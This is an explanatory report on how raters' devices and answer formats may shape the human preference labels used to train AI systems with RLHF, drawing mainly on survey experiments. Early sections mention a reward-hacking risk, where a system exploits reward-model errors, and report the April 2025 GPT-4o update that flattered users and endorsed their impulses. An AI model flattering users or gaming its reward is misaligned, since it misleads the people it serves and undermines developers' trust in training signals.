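# How device and interface affect human preference judgements used to train AI

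## How does a judgement made on a screen become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of several responses is better. The judgements come from raters, whom a company pays or invites to judge AI outputs. Developers apply RLHF mainly to large language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT, after the models have learned from very large collections of writing how to produce text. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as computer science.

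Raters use different devices and forms. A phone shows less text at once than a computer, and one form offers two buttons where another offers an eight-point scale. Survey researchers have studied for decades how such details change people's answers. There is less direct evidence on the newer question of whether they also change what AI systems learn. Most research on devices concerns surveys, while research on AI preference judgements mostly concerns the interface.

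### From a click to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), an overview for statisticians, uses a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. The first response, from Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The second, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so a recent source is worth checking. The person who compared them preferred the second.

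Suppose a rater sees this pair on a screen with a button under each response. She reads the prompt and both responses, then clicks the button under the second. The software stores a preference label, a record that one response is better than the other. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, this record consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. It has no field for the rater's device, the position of each response on the screen or the time she took, although a company may log these separately.

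Developers collect many of these labels and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score. They often start from an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a part that outputs a single number. The rest of the language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's models), and the new part combines them into the score.

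No rater has supplied a score to copy, so the scores have to come out of the comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, then e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so A has a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 points gives 88%. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102, so comparisons can show how far apart two responses are, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

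Developers fit the reward model by using the formula in reverse, adjusting the model until the labels that raters gave become as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, a score gap of about 1 point would fit best; if 50 did, the best gap would be zero. A real reward model learns from many different pairs at once, so it has to find features of responses that go with being chosen. Score gaps therefore reflect how often people clicked on one response rather than the other. The standard formula has a term for each response but none for the screen, though extensions of it can add one. If a layout consistently drew clicks towards shorter responses, the reward model would give shorter responses higher scores, just as it would if raters had thought them better.

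In the last stage the AI system writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, a system that pursued its scores without restraint could end up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying too far from the system's earlier behaviour. What they maximise is

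average score − τ × (distance from the earlier system)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Some newer methods, most notably Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the AI system on the comparisons directly. They still depend on the same labels.

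### The forms a label can take

The simplest way to collect a label is with two buttons, one for each response. Arena, a public website where people compare models, also lets visitors declare a tie. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, data collection more commonly uses a scale for the strength of the preference. A five-point version runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not choose a tie. Developers then reduced these answers to a binary signal to train the reward model, so a slight preference for A produced the same signal as a strong one.

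A rater can also score each response separately, for instance from 1 to 5. Developers can turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In a chat product, a user can give a thumbs up or thumbs down to a single response without seeing an alternative. Some training methods can use these votes without converting them into pairs.

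An AI system can make the comparisons instead of a person, and many teams new to RLHF choose this option because human data is slow and expensive to buy. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and a good share of the early batches likely to be discarded. He also says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could describe either kind.

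In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included an additional reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes combined to cause the problem, and that the votes probably amplified it because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. This is direct evidence that votes from a two-button form reached the training of a widely used model, but it doesn't show that the interface affected those votes, because OpenAI's explanation concerns what users like rather than how the buttons looked.

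### How a person arrives at an answer

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) presents these steps as part of introducing survey methodology to AI developers. Because the model comes from research on surveys, what follows about the South African comparison is inferred from the model and has not been observed in preference data.

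Comprehension means understanding the question and the options. Our rater has to decide whether "better" means more accurate, more polite or quicker to read. Retrieval means searching memory for relevant information, such as who holds the office. She must also remember the first response while she reads the second, which is harder if the screen has room for only one of them. Integration means combining all this into a judgement, perhaps by weighing the right name against some slightly tiresome advice to check it. Mapping means fitting the judgement to an option on the form. If she finds the second response a little better, she can record that small difference on an eight-point scale but not with a pair of buttons.

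People do not always take the steps in order. Seeing the options can make them go back and reinterpret the question, or bring new information to mind. A tie button, for example, might lead a rater to wonder how small a difference should count as a tie.

All this takes effort, so people often satisfice, which means they save mental effort by giving an answer that is good enough, such as the first acceptable option. Eye-tracking studies of surveys have found that respondents do not read every option when a question asks them to tick all that apply. Shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer. Respondents also tend to skip instructions and rarely click on definitions, especially when they think they already know what a term means. Eckman and colleagues point out that the labelling form for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, put extra information for three of its questions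 behind links or pop-up text. If raters behave like survey respondents, many would not have opened it.

A response style is a person's tendency to use an answer scale in a certain way whatever the content. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree or approve regardless of the question. It can affect a thumbs vote or an answer to "Is this response helpful?", but it has little effect on a choice between A and B, because neither option amounts to a yes. Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the ends of a scale. On a strength-of-preference scale, its effect would disappear once developers reduced the answers to a binary signal. It could matter a good deal when raters score each response separately. A 5 from an extreme responder and a 4 from a cautious one may express the same opinion, in which case developers who compared the two ratings would record a preference that neither rater held.

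Straightlining is giving the same answer to every item in a series. In surveys it is most common in grids, where many questions share one set of options. A rater who clicked the left-hand response forty times in a row would be doing much the same thing. Survey respondents also learn to answer "no" when a "yes" would bring up further questions, which researchers call motivated misreporting. A labelling form that asked for a written explanation whenever a rater marked a response as harmful would similarly tempt raters to leave harmful responses unmarked.

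These shortcuts matter more for opinions than for facts. People may already have a fact in memory, but they often form an opinion only when asked, so the wording, the options, the preceding questions and the look of the form can all shape it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to RLHF in *Position*, where they think many labels do not reflect settled preferences.

### Labelling compared with a survey

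The more labelling training data resembles answering a survey, the more of this research carries over. The two look very similar on screen, since in both a person reads something, sees a fixed set of answers and picks one. Both may ask for facts (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or opinions (which response is more helpful?). Eckman and colleagues argue that both also need answers that capture what the person really judges, and people who represent the relevant population. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) goes further and treats RLHF as partly a form of survey research.

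But a survey has a fixed set of different questions, while a labelling task usually repeats the same question about one item after another, and the rater often continues until she chooses to stop. She might become more accurate with practice or careless from boredom, and survey theory alone cannot settle which. The repetition resembles the grids in which survey respondents straightline most, so there is reason to look for the same behaviour among raters.

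Surveys also tend to ask people about themselves, whereas labelling tasks ask for a judgement about an object such as an image or a news article. Preference labels are closer to surveys in this respect than most labels are, because which response is better is often a matter of personal opinion, while a box drawn around a car in a photo is largely either right or wrong. Eckman and colleagues expect human feedback for future models to resemble opinion research even more.

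Survey research and preference labelling differ most in their purpose. A survey researcher wants to estimate something about a population, such as the share of American adults without health insurance, and biased answers spoil the estimate. An AI developer wants patterns that predict labels for responses nobody has judged yet. The labels on any single pair need not match public opinion exactly, as long as the whole collection reflects the population's views. A few careless clicks in random directions weaken the pattern but don't shift it. A consistent bias across thousands of comparisons is more serious, because the reward model learns it as part of the pattern and applies it to new responses.

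The resemblance makes survey findings a good source of hypotheses about preference labels, but it isn't strong enough to infer the size of an effect from them. Direct evidence from AI labelling has been slow to appear. Lambert describes the design of preference interfaces as "more of an art than a science", because researchers have done little research on how subtle changes affect the way people interact with a model.

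### Device effects and selection effects

Suppose 200 raters compare the same two responses, one long and thorough, the other short. Sixty of the 100 raters using their own phones choose the short response, compared with 45 of the 100 using computers. The share of labels for the short response is therefore 15 percentage points higher among phone users.

One possible explanation is a device effect, a change in a person's answer caused by the device they use. Some raters tire of scrolling through the long response on a phone and choose the short one, though they would have chosen the long one on a computer. The other is a selection effect, a difference between groups of answers caused by differences in who chose the device or joined the pool. Perhaps the raters who prefer to work on phones are younger, or fit the task into short breaks, and would favour brief responses on any screen.

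Both explanations could be true at once, with the device responsible for 5 of the 15 points and the choice of device for the other 10. A better phone layout might remove the device effect but would leave the selection effect, and a developer who banned phones would lose the opinions of people who prefer them. Researchers can't separate the two effects from the raw labels, but they can if they randomly assign each rater a phone or a computer. If the raters use the device they were assigned, the two groups will be alike on average, and a gap too large for chance to explain is a device effect.

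## Do people answer differently on a phone than on a computer?

In the early 2010s, survey researchers noticed that some people were using phones to answer questionnaires designed for computers. They worried that a small screen would hide part of a question, that touchscreens would cause mistakes, and that people would answer on a bus or with a friend looking on. A rater who judges AI responses on her phone works under the same conditions. But nobody in the studies below judged AI responses, so we can only infer from surveys how phones affect preference labels.

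### Experiments that assign the device

In a crossover experiment, each person answers the same questions on both devices, ideally in a random order so that practice doesn't favour one device. Researchers can then compare each person's phone answers with their computer answers, so differences between people who like phones and people who like computers don't distort the comparison.

Antoun, Couper and Conrad (2017), in *Effects of Mobile versus PC Web on Survey Response Quality*, invited 1,390 members of a Dutch probability panel (a group drawn at random from a list covering the population) to answer surveys on both a phone and a computer. The researchers expected worse answers on phones, partly because people use phones in company or while doing other things, and partly because a small touchscreen makes it harder to record an answer. Participants did multitask more and have more people around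 them on phones, but this had little effect on the quality of their answers. They answered at least as thoughtfully as on a computer and disclosed sensitive information at least as readily. They did have trouble moving a small slider or a date wheel to the value they wanted. Using a phone therefore seems to have affected mapping, the last of the four steps of answering, but not the judgement itself. Letting people answer with two large buttons should avoid most of that trouble.

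*Web Surveys by Smartphone and Tablets Effects on Survey Responses* (Tourangeau, Maitland and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the task of comparing two AI responses. Its field experiment compared smartphones, tablets and laptops, and one part examined how people decide which of two options is preferable. The researchers reasoned that people are more likely to notice and use information that is easy to see. Phone users may have to scroll to reach the last options, so the order of the options could affect them more than it affects laptop users. Surrounding questions and definitions might also affect phone users more. The researchers designed their tests to maximize any effect of screen size. Option order, context and the way people evaluated the options all influenced the answers, but the study found few differences between devices.

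Finding few differences between phone and computer answers is more informative if the test was designed to produce them than if it was an ordinary questionnaire. But survey options usually take up a few lines, while two AI responses can each fill several phone screens. An experiment with short options would not show how much this difference in length matters.

In *Smartphones vs PCs*, Toninelli and Revilla (2016) repeated a crossover experiment in Spain that Mavletova and Couper had run in Russia. They recruited people who had both a phone and a computer from an opt-in panel, whose members sign up themselves. They randomly assigned each person to a computer, a phone with a layout adapted to small screens, or a phone that showed the computer layout. A week after the first round ended, they assigned everyone again. Of the 1,800 people who finished the first round, 1,608 also finished the second.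 Some groups kept the same device and layout, so the researchers could check whether answers changed just because people were answering a second time.

Toninelli and Revilla chose sensitive topics because people might hide more when a bystander can see their phone. In one set of questions, people rated how far 15 kinds of behaviour, such as cheating on taxes or having casual sex, can be justified. These ratings are opinions, so they are more like preference labels than answers about income or drinking are. The researchers turned them into a scale from 0 (none of the behaviours can ever be justified) to 100 (all of them always can). People averaged 22.3 on computers, 21.4 on phones with the computer layout and 21.1 on phones with an adapted layout. After adjustment for age, gender, location and the presence of other people, the gap between computers and phones with the computer layout was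 0.45 points, with a standard error of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so a device effect of several points on this scale is unlikely.

Reports of drinking and of the respondents' own deviant behaviour were just as close. Only reported income differed, and it was about €51 a month lower on the adapted phone layout than on the unadapted one. This could be due to chance, since five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The difference was also no longer significant when the researchers compared all phones with computers. However, Mavletova and Couper had also found that people reported lower incomes and less drinking on mobile devices.

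Random assignment only works if people use the device they are assigned. *The use of PCs, smartphones and tablets in a probability based panel* (Lugtig and Toepoel, 2015) gives examples of people who didn't. In an American experiment, about 23% of those assigned to a computer used a phone, and in a Russian one, about 13% of those assigned to a phone used a computer. The Spanish researchers excluded 296 people who did not switch to the device requested. Excluding such people may mean the remaining groups are no longer alike.

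Metzler (2018) compared people who answered on the device they preferred with people who answered on the other one. Preference made no difference to most measures of quality, and the remaining results contradicted each other. This gives little support to some researchers' objection that experiments exaggerate device effects because people answer worse on a device they would not have chosen. Preference had a stronger effect on whether people followed the instruction to use a particular device.

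### People who switched by themselves

Some panel members use a phone one month and a computer the next without anyone asking them to. Lugtig and Toepoel used these switches as a rough substitute for a crossover. Over six monthly questionnaires in 2013, they followed 6,226 members of the Dutch panel that Antoun and colleagues also studied. They had no true answers to check against, so they counted signs of satisficing, such as skipped questions and short comments. Struminskaya, Weyandt and Bosnjak applied a similar method to 2,913 members of a German probability panel in *The Effects of Questionnaire Completion Using Mobile Devices on Data Quality* (2015).

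| | Dutch panel: computer | Dutch panel: tablet | Dutch panel: phone | German panel: computer | German panel: tablet | German panel: phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightlining | 10.0% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Answered an optional open question | 4.0% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Average characters written there | 6.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 13.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Average time in seconds | 803 | 726 | 860 | 1,445 | 1,500 | 1,863 |

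In both panels, phone users also skipped more questions. Dutch phone users skipped 12.2% of the questions about the survey itself, compared with 4.1% for computer users. German phone users skipped an average of 0.47 out of 13 items, compared with 0.19 for computer users. The device accounted for no more than half a percent of the variation in any of the Dutch measures, even though some of these gaps look large.

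If phones cause skipping, the same person should skip more in months when she uses a phone. Lugtig and Toepoel examined 19,264 pairs of consecutive questionnaires and found that most signs of satisficing did not change significantly when people switched devices. They concluded that there is a selection effect, in which people who tend to answer carelessly are also more likely to choose a phone or tablet.

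The evidence for this is better for tablets than for phones. Phones accounted for only 1% to 3% of the completed questionnaires, and some of the changes between phone and computer were large but not statistically significant. With so few switches, the researchers could easily have missed a real device effect. People also chose when to switch, so a change may have come from something other than the device, such as being short of time that month.

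Two measures did improve significantly when people moved from a phone to a computer. They ticked more answers in lists where several could apply, and they rated the questionnaire more favourably. That rating is a judgement of quality, like a rater's score, and the annoyance of answering on a phone may have lowered it. A rater on a phone might likewise mark a response down because it was tiresome to scroll through. This matters most when raters score each response separately. When they compare two responses, the annoyance would apply to both and mostly cancel out, unless one was much longer.

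Struminskaya and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, attributing most of the differences to the devices. They had more phone users, who completed 8% to 11% of the questionnaires, and they had 12,598 pairs of questionnaires. When the same people switched between phone and computer, their completion time changed the most. Switching also changed how often they chose options on the left of a scale. People who moved from a computer to a phone or tablet became less likely to answer the open question.

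The German team then divided the variation in each measure into differences between people and differences between occasions, which include the device and other circumstances such as noise or hurry. Differences between people accounted for about 75% of the variation in straightlining, compared with 17% of the variation in skipped questions. So some people straightline on any device, whereas skipping depends much more on the circumstances. A device effect is therefore more plausible for skipping than for straightlining, although noise or hurry could also be responsible.

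Layout may explain part of the disagreement between the two teams. Lugtig and Toepoel describe Dutch survey software that adapted each page to the screen, whereas the German questionnaire showed phone users the computer layout. Only the German questionnaire put its questions for detecting straightlining in a grid.

### People who chose one device

*Device effects on survey response quality* (Clement, Severin-Nielsen and Shamshiri-Petersen, 2020) tested seven signs of low-quality answering and found that none differed consistently between phones and computers. The study used two samples from the Danish civil register, 1,865 people in 2018 and 1,139 in 2019. Each person answered once, on a device of their choice, so the analysis adjusted for gender, age and education to account for differences between the people who chose phones and those who chose computers. One survey was about religion and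 the other about inequality, so a difference that appeared in both would be unlikely to come from the topic or from chance.

Décieux and Sischka (2024), in *Comparing Data Quality and Response Behavior Between Smartphone, Tablet, and Computer Devices*, studied 4,163 people who had emigrated from Germany. Phone users were younger than computer users, more often women (57% against 49%) and less often highly educated (69% against 80%). The researchers therefore weighted each person's answers so that the groups matched in age, gender, education and household type. For example, an older man on a phone might count for more than a young woman on a phone, because older men were scarce among phone users. Weighting cannot balance unmeasured characteristics, such as patience.

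With these weights, phone users skipped fewer questions than computer users, whereas in the Dutch and German panels they skipped more. Phone users gave more answers such as "don't know", but these were rare on every device. The questionnaire adapted its layout to phones, which may be why the differences were smaller than in earlier research.

### Agreement, extreme answers and straightlining

Clement and colleagues measured acquiescence by counting how often each person chose "Strongly agree", whatever the question. In 2018, phone users' odds of being in roughly the top quarter on this count were 1.46 times those of computer users, after the adjustments. If 25% of computer users were in that group, about 33% of phone users would be. The difference did not appear in 2019, but that survey had 11 suitable questions instead of 19 and the analysis covered fewer than half as many people, so it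 was less likely to detect an effect of the same size. This is weak evidence that phones make people more likely to agree, because only one of the two surveys showed a difference and people chose their own device.

The Spanish experiment, which used random assignment, offers an indirect check on whether phones make people more inclined to say yes. Toninelli and Revilla asked 15 yes-or-no questions about things people had done, such as stealing from a shop. Answering yes out of habit would raise the share of yes answers, but the average share was about 20% in all three conditions. Phones may still have made people more inclined to say yes while also making them more reluctant to admit to theft with somebody sitting next to them, so that the two effects cancelled out.

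The Danish count can't separate acquiescence from extreme responding, because "Strongly agree" is both an agreement and the end of a scale. None of the Dutch, German or Danish teams counted how often people chose either end. Clement and colleagues counted midpoint choices and found no device effect in either year. PIE Lab's *Device effects* (2023) reports an exploratory analysis of personality questions in which 975 people gave the same average answers whichever device they had chosen. But averages can miss extreme responding, because someone who alternates between 1 and 6 on a six-point scale has the same average as someone who alternates between 3 and 4.

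Results on straightlining are mixed. The German panel had more of it on phones, the Dutch panel had slightly less, and the 2019 Danish survey found no difference. Clement and colleagues also describe an experiment with iPhone owners in which Keusch and Yan found less straightlining on phones. Décieux and Sischka found that phone users' answers varied about 8% more within a set of questions, as measured by their index. However, their software showed computer users a grid and phone users one question at a time, so the layout may explain the difference.

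In the Spanish crossover, which assigned devices at random, answers to one grid varied less on phones. *PCs versus Smartphones in answering web surveys* (Revilla, Toninelli and Ochoa, 2016) reports that even this difference depended on which questions the grid contained. Together, the studies give no good reason to expect that phones generally affect straightlining. A labelling form usually shows one comparison at a time, which further weakens the analogy with grids.

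### The order of the options

A phone could encourage people to settle for one of the first options in a list by hiding the rest. The largest gap of this kind appeared in the Dutch panel. In questions that allowed several answers, the share choosing the first option was 14.3% on phones, 4.8% on tablets and 4.4% on computers. Lugtig and Toepoel expected some of these lists not to fit on a phone screen. However, few people answered on phones, and the researchers did not track choices of the first option among the seven measures they followed when people switched device. The gap could therefore be due to differences between the people who used each device.

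The other studies offer little evidence that order effects are stronger on phones. Tourangeau and colleagues tried to produce a stronger order effect on small screens but, as in their other tests, saw few differences between devices. Clement and colleagues found no tendency for phone users to choose the first option. In the German panel, phone users chose the two left-hand options slightly less often than computer users did, and Struminskaya and colleagues speculated that zooming in had drawn people towards the middle of the scale.

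In the Spanish experiment, people also ranked options by clicking on them in order, which resembles a labelling task where raters rank several AI responses from best to worst. The top-ranked option was the same on computers and phones, but the lower positions varied slightly. Phone users were also less likely to rank as many options as the instructions required. If raters did the same, a developer could rely on their top choice from either device but would need to be more careful with comparisons between lower-ranked responses. The adapted phone layout did worse than the unadapted one on these questions. It avoided sideways scrolling by using longer vertical lists, and people favoured the options near the top.

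### Time and distraction

People usually take longer to answer on a phone. In the Spanish crossover, Revilla and colleagues found longer median times on phones for grids, open questions and ranking tasks, so the difference does not depend on who chose a phone. Its size varies considerably between studies. Phone users took 29% longer than computer users in the German panel, which had not adapted its pages, and 7% longer in the Dutch one. Décieux and Sischka, whose questionnaire adapted to the screen, found a difference of only about 3% on their index of time per page.

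One exception is the 2018 Danish survey, in which phone users were more likely than computer users to be among the fastest quarter of respondents. The difference was no longer significant after Clement and colleagues adjusted for gender, age and education.

Taking longer to answer on a phone does not necessarily mean thinking more. Struminskaya and colleagues cite work by Couper and Peterson in which connection speed explained only a small part of the extra time, and scrolling on a small display was a more plausible cause than multitasking. A developer who treated slow labels as careful ones would therefore mistake time phone raters spent scrolling for time spent thinking.

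Phone users are more likely than computer users to answer with other people present. In the Spanish experiment, others were present for 27.0% of phone users and 19.8% of computer users in the first round, and for 29.4% and 16.8% in the second. These people were seldom strangers, since about 80% of phone users answered from home. In the earlier Russian experiment, 45% of people using mobile devices answered away from home, so answering from home may have become more common as smartphones spread. Toninelli and Revilla tested whether the presence of others changed the answers to their sensitive questions and found no significant effect on any of the five measures.

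Researchers disagree about whether phone users are more distracted, largely because they measure different things. Antoun and colleagues found more multitasking on phones. In Spain, about 75% of phone users and 71% of computer users said they had done something else while answering, a difference that was not significant in either round. Décieux and Sischka instead used software to record each time somebody left the survey page for 30 seconds or more, which happened about 0.4 times per person on computers and 0.2 times on phones. Such software can detect a rater checking her email in another window, but not a conversation or a television. Computer users may well switch to other windows more often, while phone users may have more going on around them.

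The Spanish researchers tested attention more directly by placing an instruction among the questions to select no answer and click on the text instead. Among computer users, 89.0% followed it in the first round and 84.5% in the second, compared with 81.6% and 76.7% of phone users who saw the computer layout. Both groups saw the instruction inside the same grid, so the gap of 7 to 8 percentage points is an effect of the device rather than the design. The gap disappeared on phones with the adapted layout, where 88.8% followed the instruction in the first round and 89.2% in the second. However, the adapted layout showed the instruction as a separate question, which made it easier to notice.

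This result matters for AI labels because many labelling tasks come with written instructions about what counts as a better response. A rater who uses a phone to open a page designed for computers may be more likely to miss them. None of these studies tested this with raters, but adapting the page for phones takes little work.

### Writing and giving up

People write less on phones. In the Spanish crossover, computer users typed more characters per answer than people using the unadapted phone layout, by about 11 to 22 depending on the question. Décieux and Sischka estimated that open answers were 38% shorter on phones than on computers. Typing on a touchscreen is a plausible reason, though Struminskaya and colleagues could not tell which tablet users had attached a keyboard.

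Some labelling forms ask raters to explain their choice in writing. Judging by the surveys, raters on phones would write shorter explanations, but we can infer little from this about the choices themselves. The Spanish researchers found no difference between devices in how often people left open questions blank or filled them with nonsense. Shorter text probably reflects the effort of typing more than a lack of opinions.

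Phone users also give up more often. Clement and colleagues summarise a review of 13 studies in which an average of about 13% of people on mobile devices abandoned the survey, compared with about 5% on computers. Décieux and Sischka found that phone users had about twice the risk of dropping out, even with a layout adapted to their screens. The early pages where they dropped out included a long series of questions about their move abroad and the first set of questions that computer users saw as a grid.

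When a device makes some raters quit, it changes who is left to answer. Suppose only the most patient raters on phones finish comparisons between very long responses. The phone labels for those comparisons would then overrepresent patient people, even if the developer had assigned devices at random. A researcher who looked only at finished labels could easily miss this.

### Consistency and accuracy

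There is less evidence on test–retest consistency, which is how closely a person's answers to the same item agree over time. Respondents to the Danish surveys each answered only once, and Décieux and Sischka analysed only the first round of the German emigrant survey. The Dutch panel's topics changed every month, so Lugtig and Toepoel could not compare repeated answers to the same question.

The Spanish experiment was better placed to show whether individuals change their answers more often on phones than on computers. It asked the same people the same questions twice, a week or two apart, and kept one group on computers and two on phones in both rounds. Toninelli and Revilla used these groups to look for shifts in the average, but did not report how often individuals changed their answers in each group. The average would stay the same if half the people moved up by five points and the other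 half moved down by five.

Struminskaya and colleagues report that Antoun compared survey answers with existing records and found that phone users gave their age and date of birth less accurately. Most people know their own birthday, so they probably made the mistakes while entering the date. Preference labels have no such record to check against, so a label from a mistaken tap on a phone looks the same as an intended one.

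### Which differences survive random assignment?

The experiments provide good evidence that phones make people slower and lead them to write less. They also show that small sliders and date wheels are harder to use on phones, and that people are more likely to miss an instruction when a phone displays a page designed for a computer. Differences between people who prefer phones and those who don't do not explain these results. The evidence that phones change opinions is much weaker. In the Spanish experiment, the average opinion stayed within about a point on a 100-point scale, and the people who ranked options kept the same favourite.

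Phone users in the Dutch panel had high rates of skipping and of choosing the first option, but they picked their own device, and no experiment here confirms that the phone was responsible. The same applies to the extra "Strongly agree" answers in the 2018 Danish survey. For a short comparison on a page adapted to the screen, the best guess from surveys is that a phone changes the average preference very little. The effect is harder to predict for long AI responses, because the survey experiments did not require people to read and remember several screens of text before choosing.

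## How do answer format and screen layout change responses?

The experiments on phones mostly tested whether the same question gets the same answer on two devices. But software often changes a question's format to fit a phone's small screen. A grid becomes a series of separate questions, and a scale that ran across the page runs down it instead. If people answer the two formats differently, phone and computer users will give different answers even if the device itself has no effect.

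Leaving the page as it is can also cause problems, such as the missed instructions in the Spanish experiment. In a webinar, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) listed ways to deal with phone users, including changing nothing and blocking them. Developers who collect preference labels have the same options.

Most evidence on format again comes from surveys, so its implications for preference labels are inferred. However, two experiments in which raters classified tweets found format effects in data labelling itself.

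### Sliders and buttons

People answer on a slider by dragging a handle along a line, and on a button scale with a single click. Brucks and Levav (2026), in *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, found that dragging shifts answers towards the handle's starting point. They ran ten experiments with nearly 23,000 people. In one, half the participants used a slider and half used buttons, all on computers. Everyone had to deselect a button at the start of the scale, so both groups began at the same point.

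Stanford University's *Why clicks and movements matter in digital survey responses* (2025), a summary of the research, gives an example in which people rated the statement "I am bossy" from 1 to 8. The average rating was 3.77 with a slider and 4.02 with buttons. When the slider's handle started on the right, people tended to pick answers closer to the right.

Slider users touched the scale sooner than button users but took about as long to settle on an answer, so they seem to have decided while dragging. The handle passes the options near its starting point first, and people are more likely to choose an option they have noticed. Some participants instead quickly dragged the handle straight to the far end, and Brucks thinks they already knew they wanted an extreme answer.

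A quarter of a point is only about 4% of the distance from 1 to 8. If a rater scored two AI responses on the same slider, the pull would affect both scores and mostly cancel out when a developer compared them. The pull would matter more if computers showed a slider and phones showed buttons, because the same score would then mean slightly different things on each device.

The slider handle's starting point can cause much larger problems if people can leave it there. Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015), in *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, surveyed about 1,200 users each of phones, tablets and computers from an American opt-in panel. People chose their own device, but the researchers randomly assigned the answer format within each device group. Half the participants got buttons, and the others got a slider whose handle started at the left, in the middle, at the right or just outside the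 scale. They all answered 22 questions about car insurance on 5-point or 11-point scales.

People whose slider handle started at the right left an average of about 8 questions blank on the 5-point version and 7 on the 11-point version. The right-hand end usually meant a good opinion of the insurer, which most customers had. A satisfied customer who saw the handle already at "excellent" could go to the next page without touching it, and the software would record no answer. The instructions asked people to click on the handle if it already marked their answer, but many seem not to have done so. Similarly, people whose handle started in the middle of a 5-point scale recorded about 85% fewer middle answers than people using the other formats.

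These blanks distorted the results. On the 5-point version, the total for the ten questions rating the insurer was about 14 points lower with sliders that started at the right than with buttons. Computer users' totals were only about 2 points higher than phone users', so a poor choice of slider changed the results far more than the device did. When the researchers filled each blank with the handle's starting position, the differences between formats became negligible. Sliders that started at the left or outside the scale gave about the same totals as buttons even without this correction.

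This seems to contradict Brucks and Levav, because a handle on the right led to fewer high answers, not more. The results probably differ because Buskirk and colleagues let people skip questions. They describe an earlier experiment by Sellers that required an answer to every question, in which people did give answers closer to the starting point. So a slider seems to shift answers towards its starting point if the form requires an answer, and to record fewer answers there if it doesn't.

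Toepoel and Funke (2018), in *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons*, also found lower average scores and more missing answers with sliders than with buttons. Lines that people clicked performed better than lines with a handle to drag. However, MeasuringU, a consultancy that studies how people use products, found no substantial difference in average scores between sliders and numbered buttons. The problems therefore seem to depend on how a particular slider works.

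Designers may be tempted to use sliders on phones because sliders take up little space and phone users like them. Among participants in Buskirk and colleagues' study who had a preference, 57% of phone users preferred sliders, compared with 21% of computer users. However, phone users have trouble setting small sliders accurately. Starting the handle outside the scale avoids the problem of blanks, but it needs extra room on a narrow screen and was the least popular starting position. Buttons are therefore the safer choice for a labelling form, even if some raters would enjoy a slider more.

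### Grids, vertical scales and long lists

A grid saves space, but its columns of identical options make it easy to straightline, or pick the same option for every question. Showing one question at a time removes the columns but requires more screens.

Long grids are the clearest case of a phone forcing a change of format. In their introduction to *The Collection of Survey Data using Mixed Devices*, a 2015 journal issue, Toepoel and Lugtig call such grids unsuitable for small devices and conclude that differences between devices seem minimal when designers build a questionnaire for all of them. One study in the issue, by Andreadis, examined a website for voters that showed everyone one short question per page with large buttons. Phone and computer users gave answers of almost the same quality, although phone users took about 20% longer.

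Giving everyone the same layout also avoids confusing the effect of layout with the effect of device, a problem with Décieux and Sischka's grids, which only computer users saw. The same problem could affect AI labels if a form asked raters to score a response for accuracy, tone and safety in a grid on computers but on separate screens on phones. If the phone scores varied more, a developer might conclude that phone raters were thinking harder, when computer raters were just clicking the same score down a column.

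Whether a scale is vertical or horizontal probably matters less. Buskirk and colleagues mention an experiment by Funke and others in which vertical and horizontal sliders differed only in how long people took to answer. This makes sense for a scale from "poor" to "excellent", because people can guess roughly where their answer will be without reading every label.

They can't do this with a list of unrelated options, so someone who settles for the first acceptable answer may never reach the last ones. Evidence on whether phones make this worse is mixed. People favoured the top of the Spanish ranking lists, but Tourangeau and colleagues found little difference between devices. Two AI responses are more like unrelated options than points on a scale, so stacking them instead of showing them side by side could affect judgements more than changing the orientation of a rating scale.

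The order of options can also produce what looks like a response style. If a list begins with "strongly agree", a person who picks the first option to save effort will seem inclined both to agree and to give extreme answers. Showing the list in reverse to half the participants would help distinguish the two, since a person who really tends to agree would still choose "strongly agree" at the bottom.

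### Which options to offer

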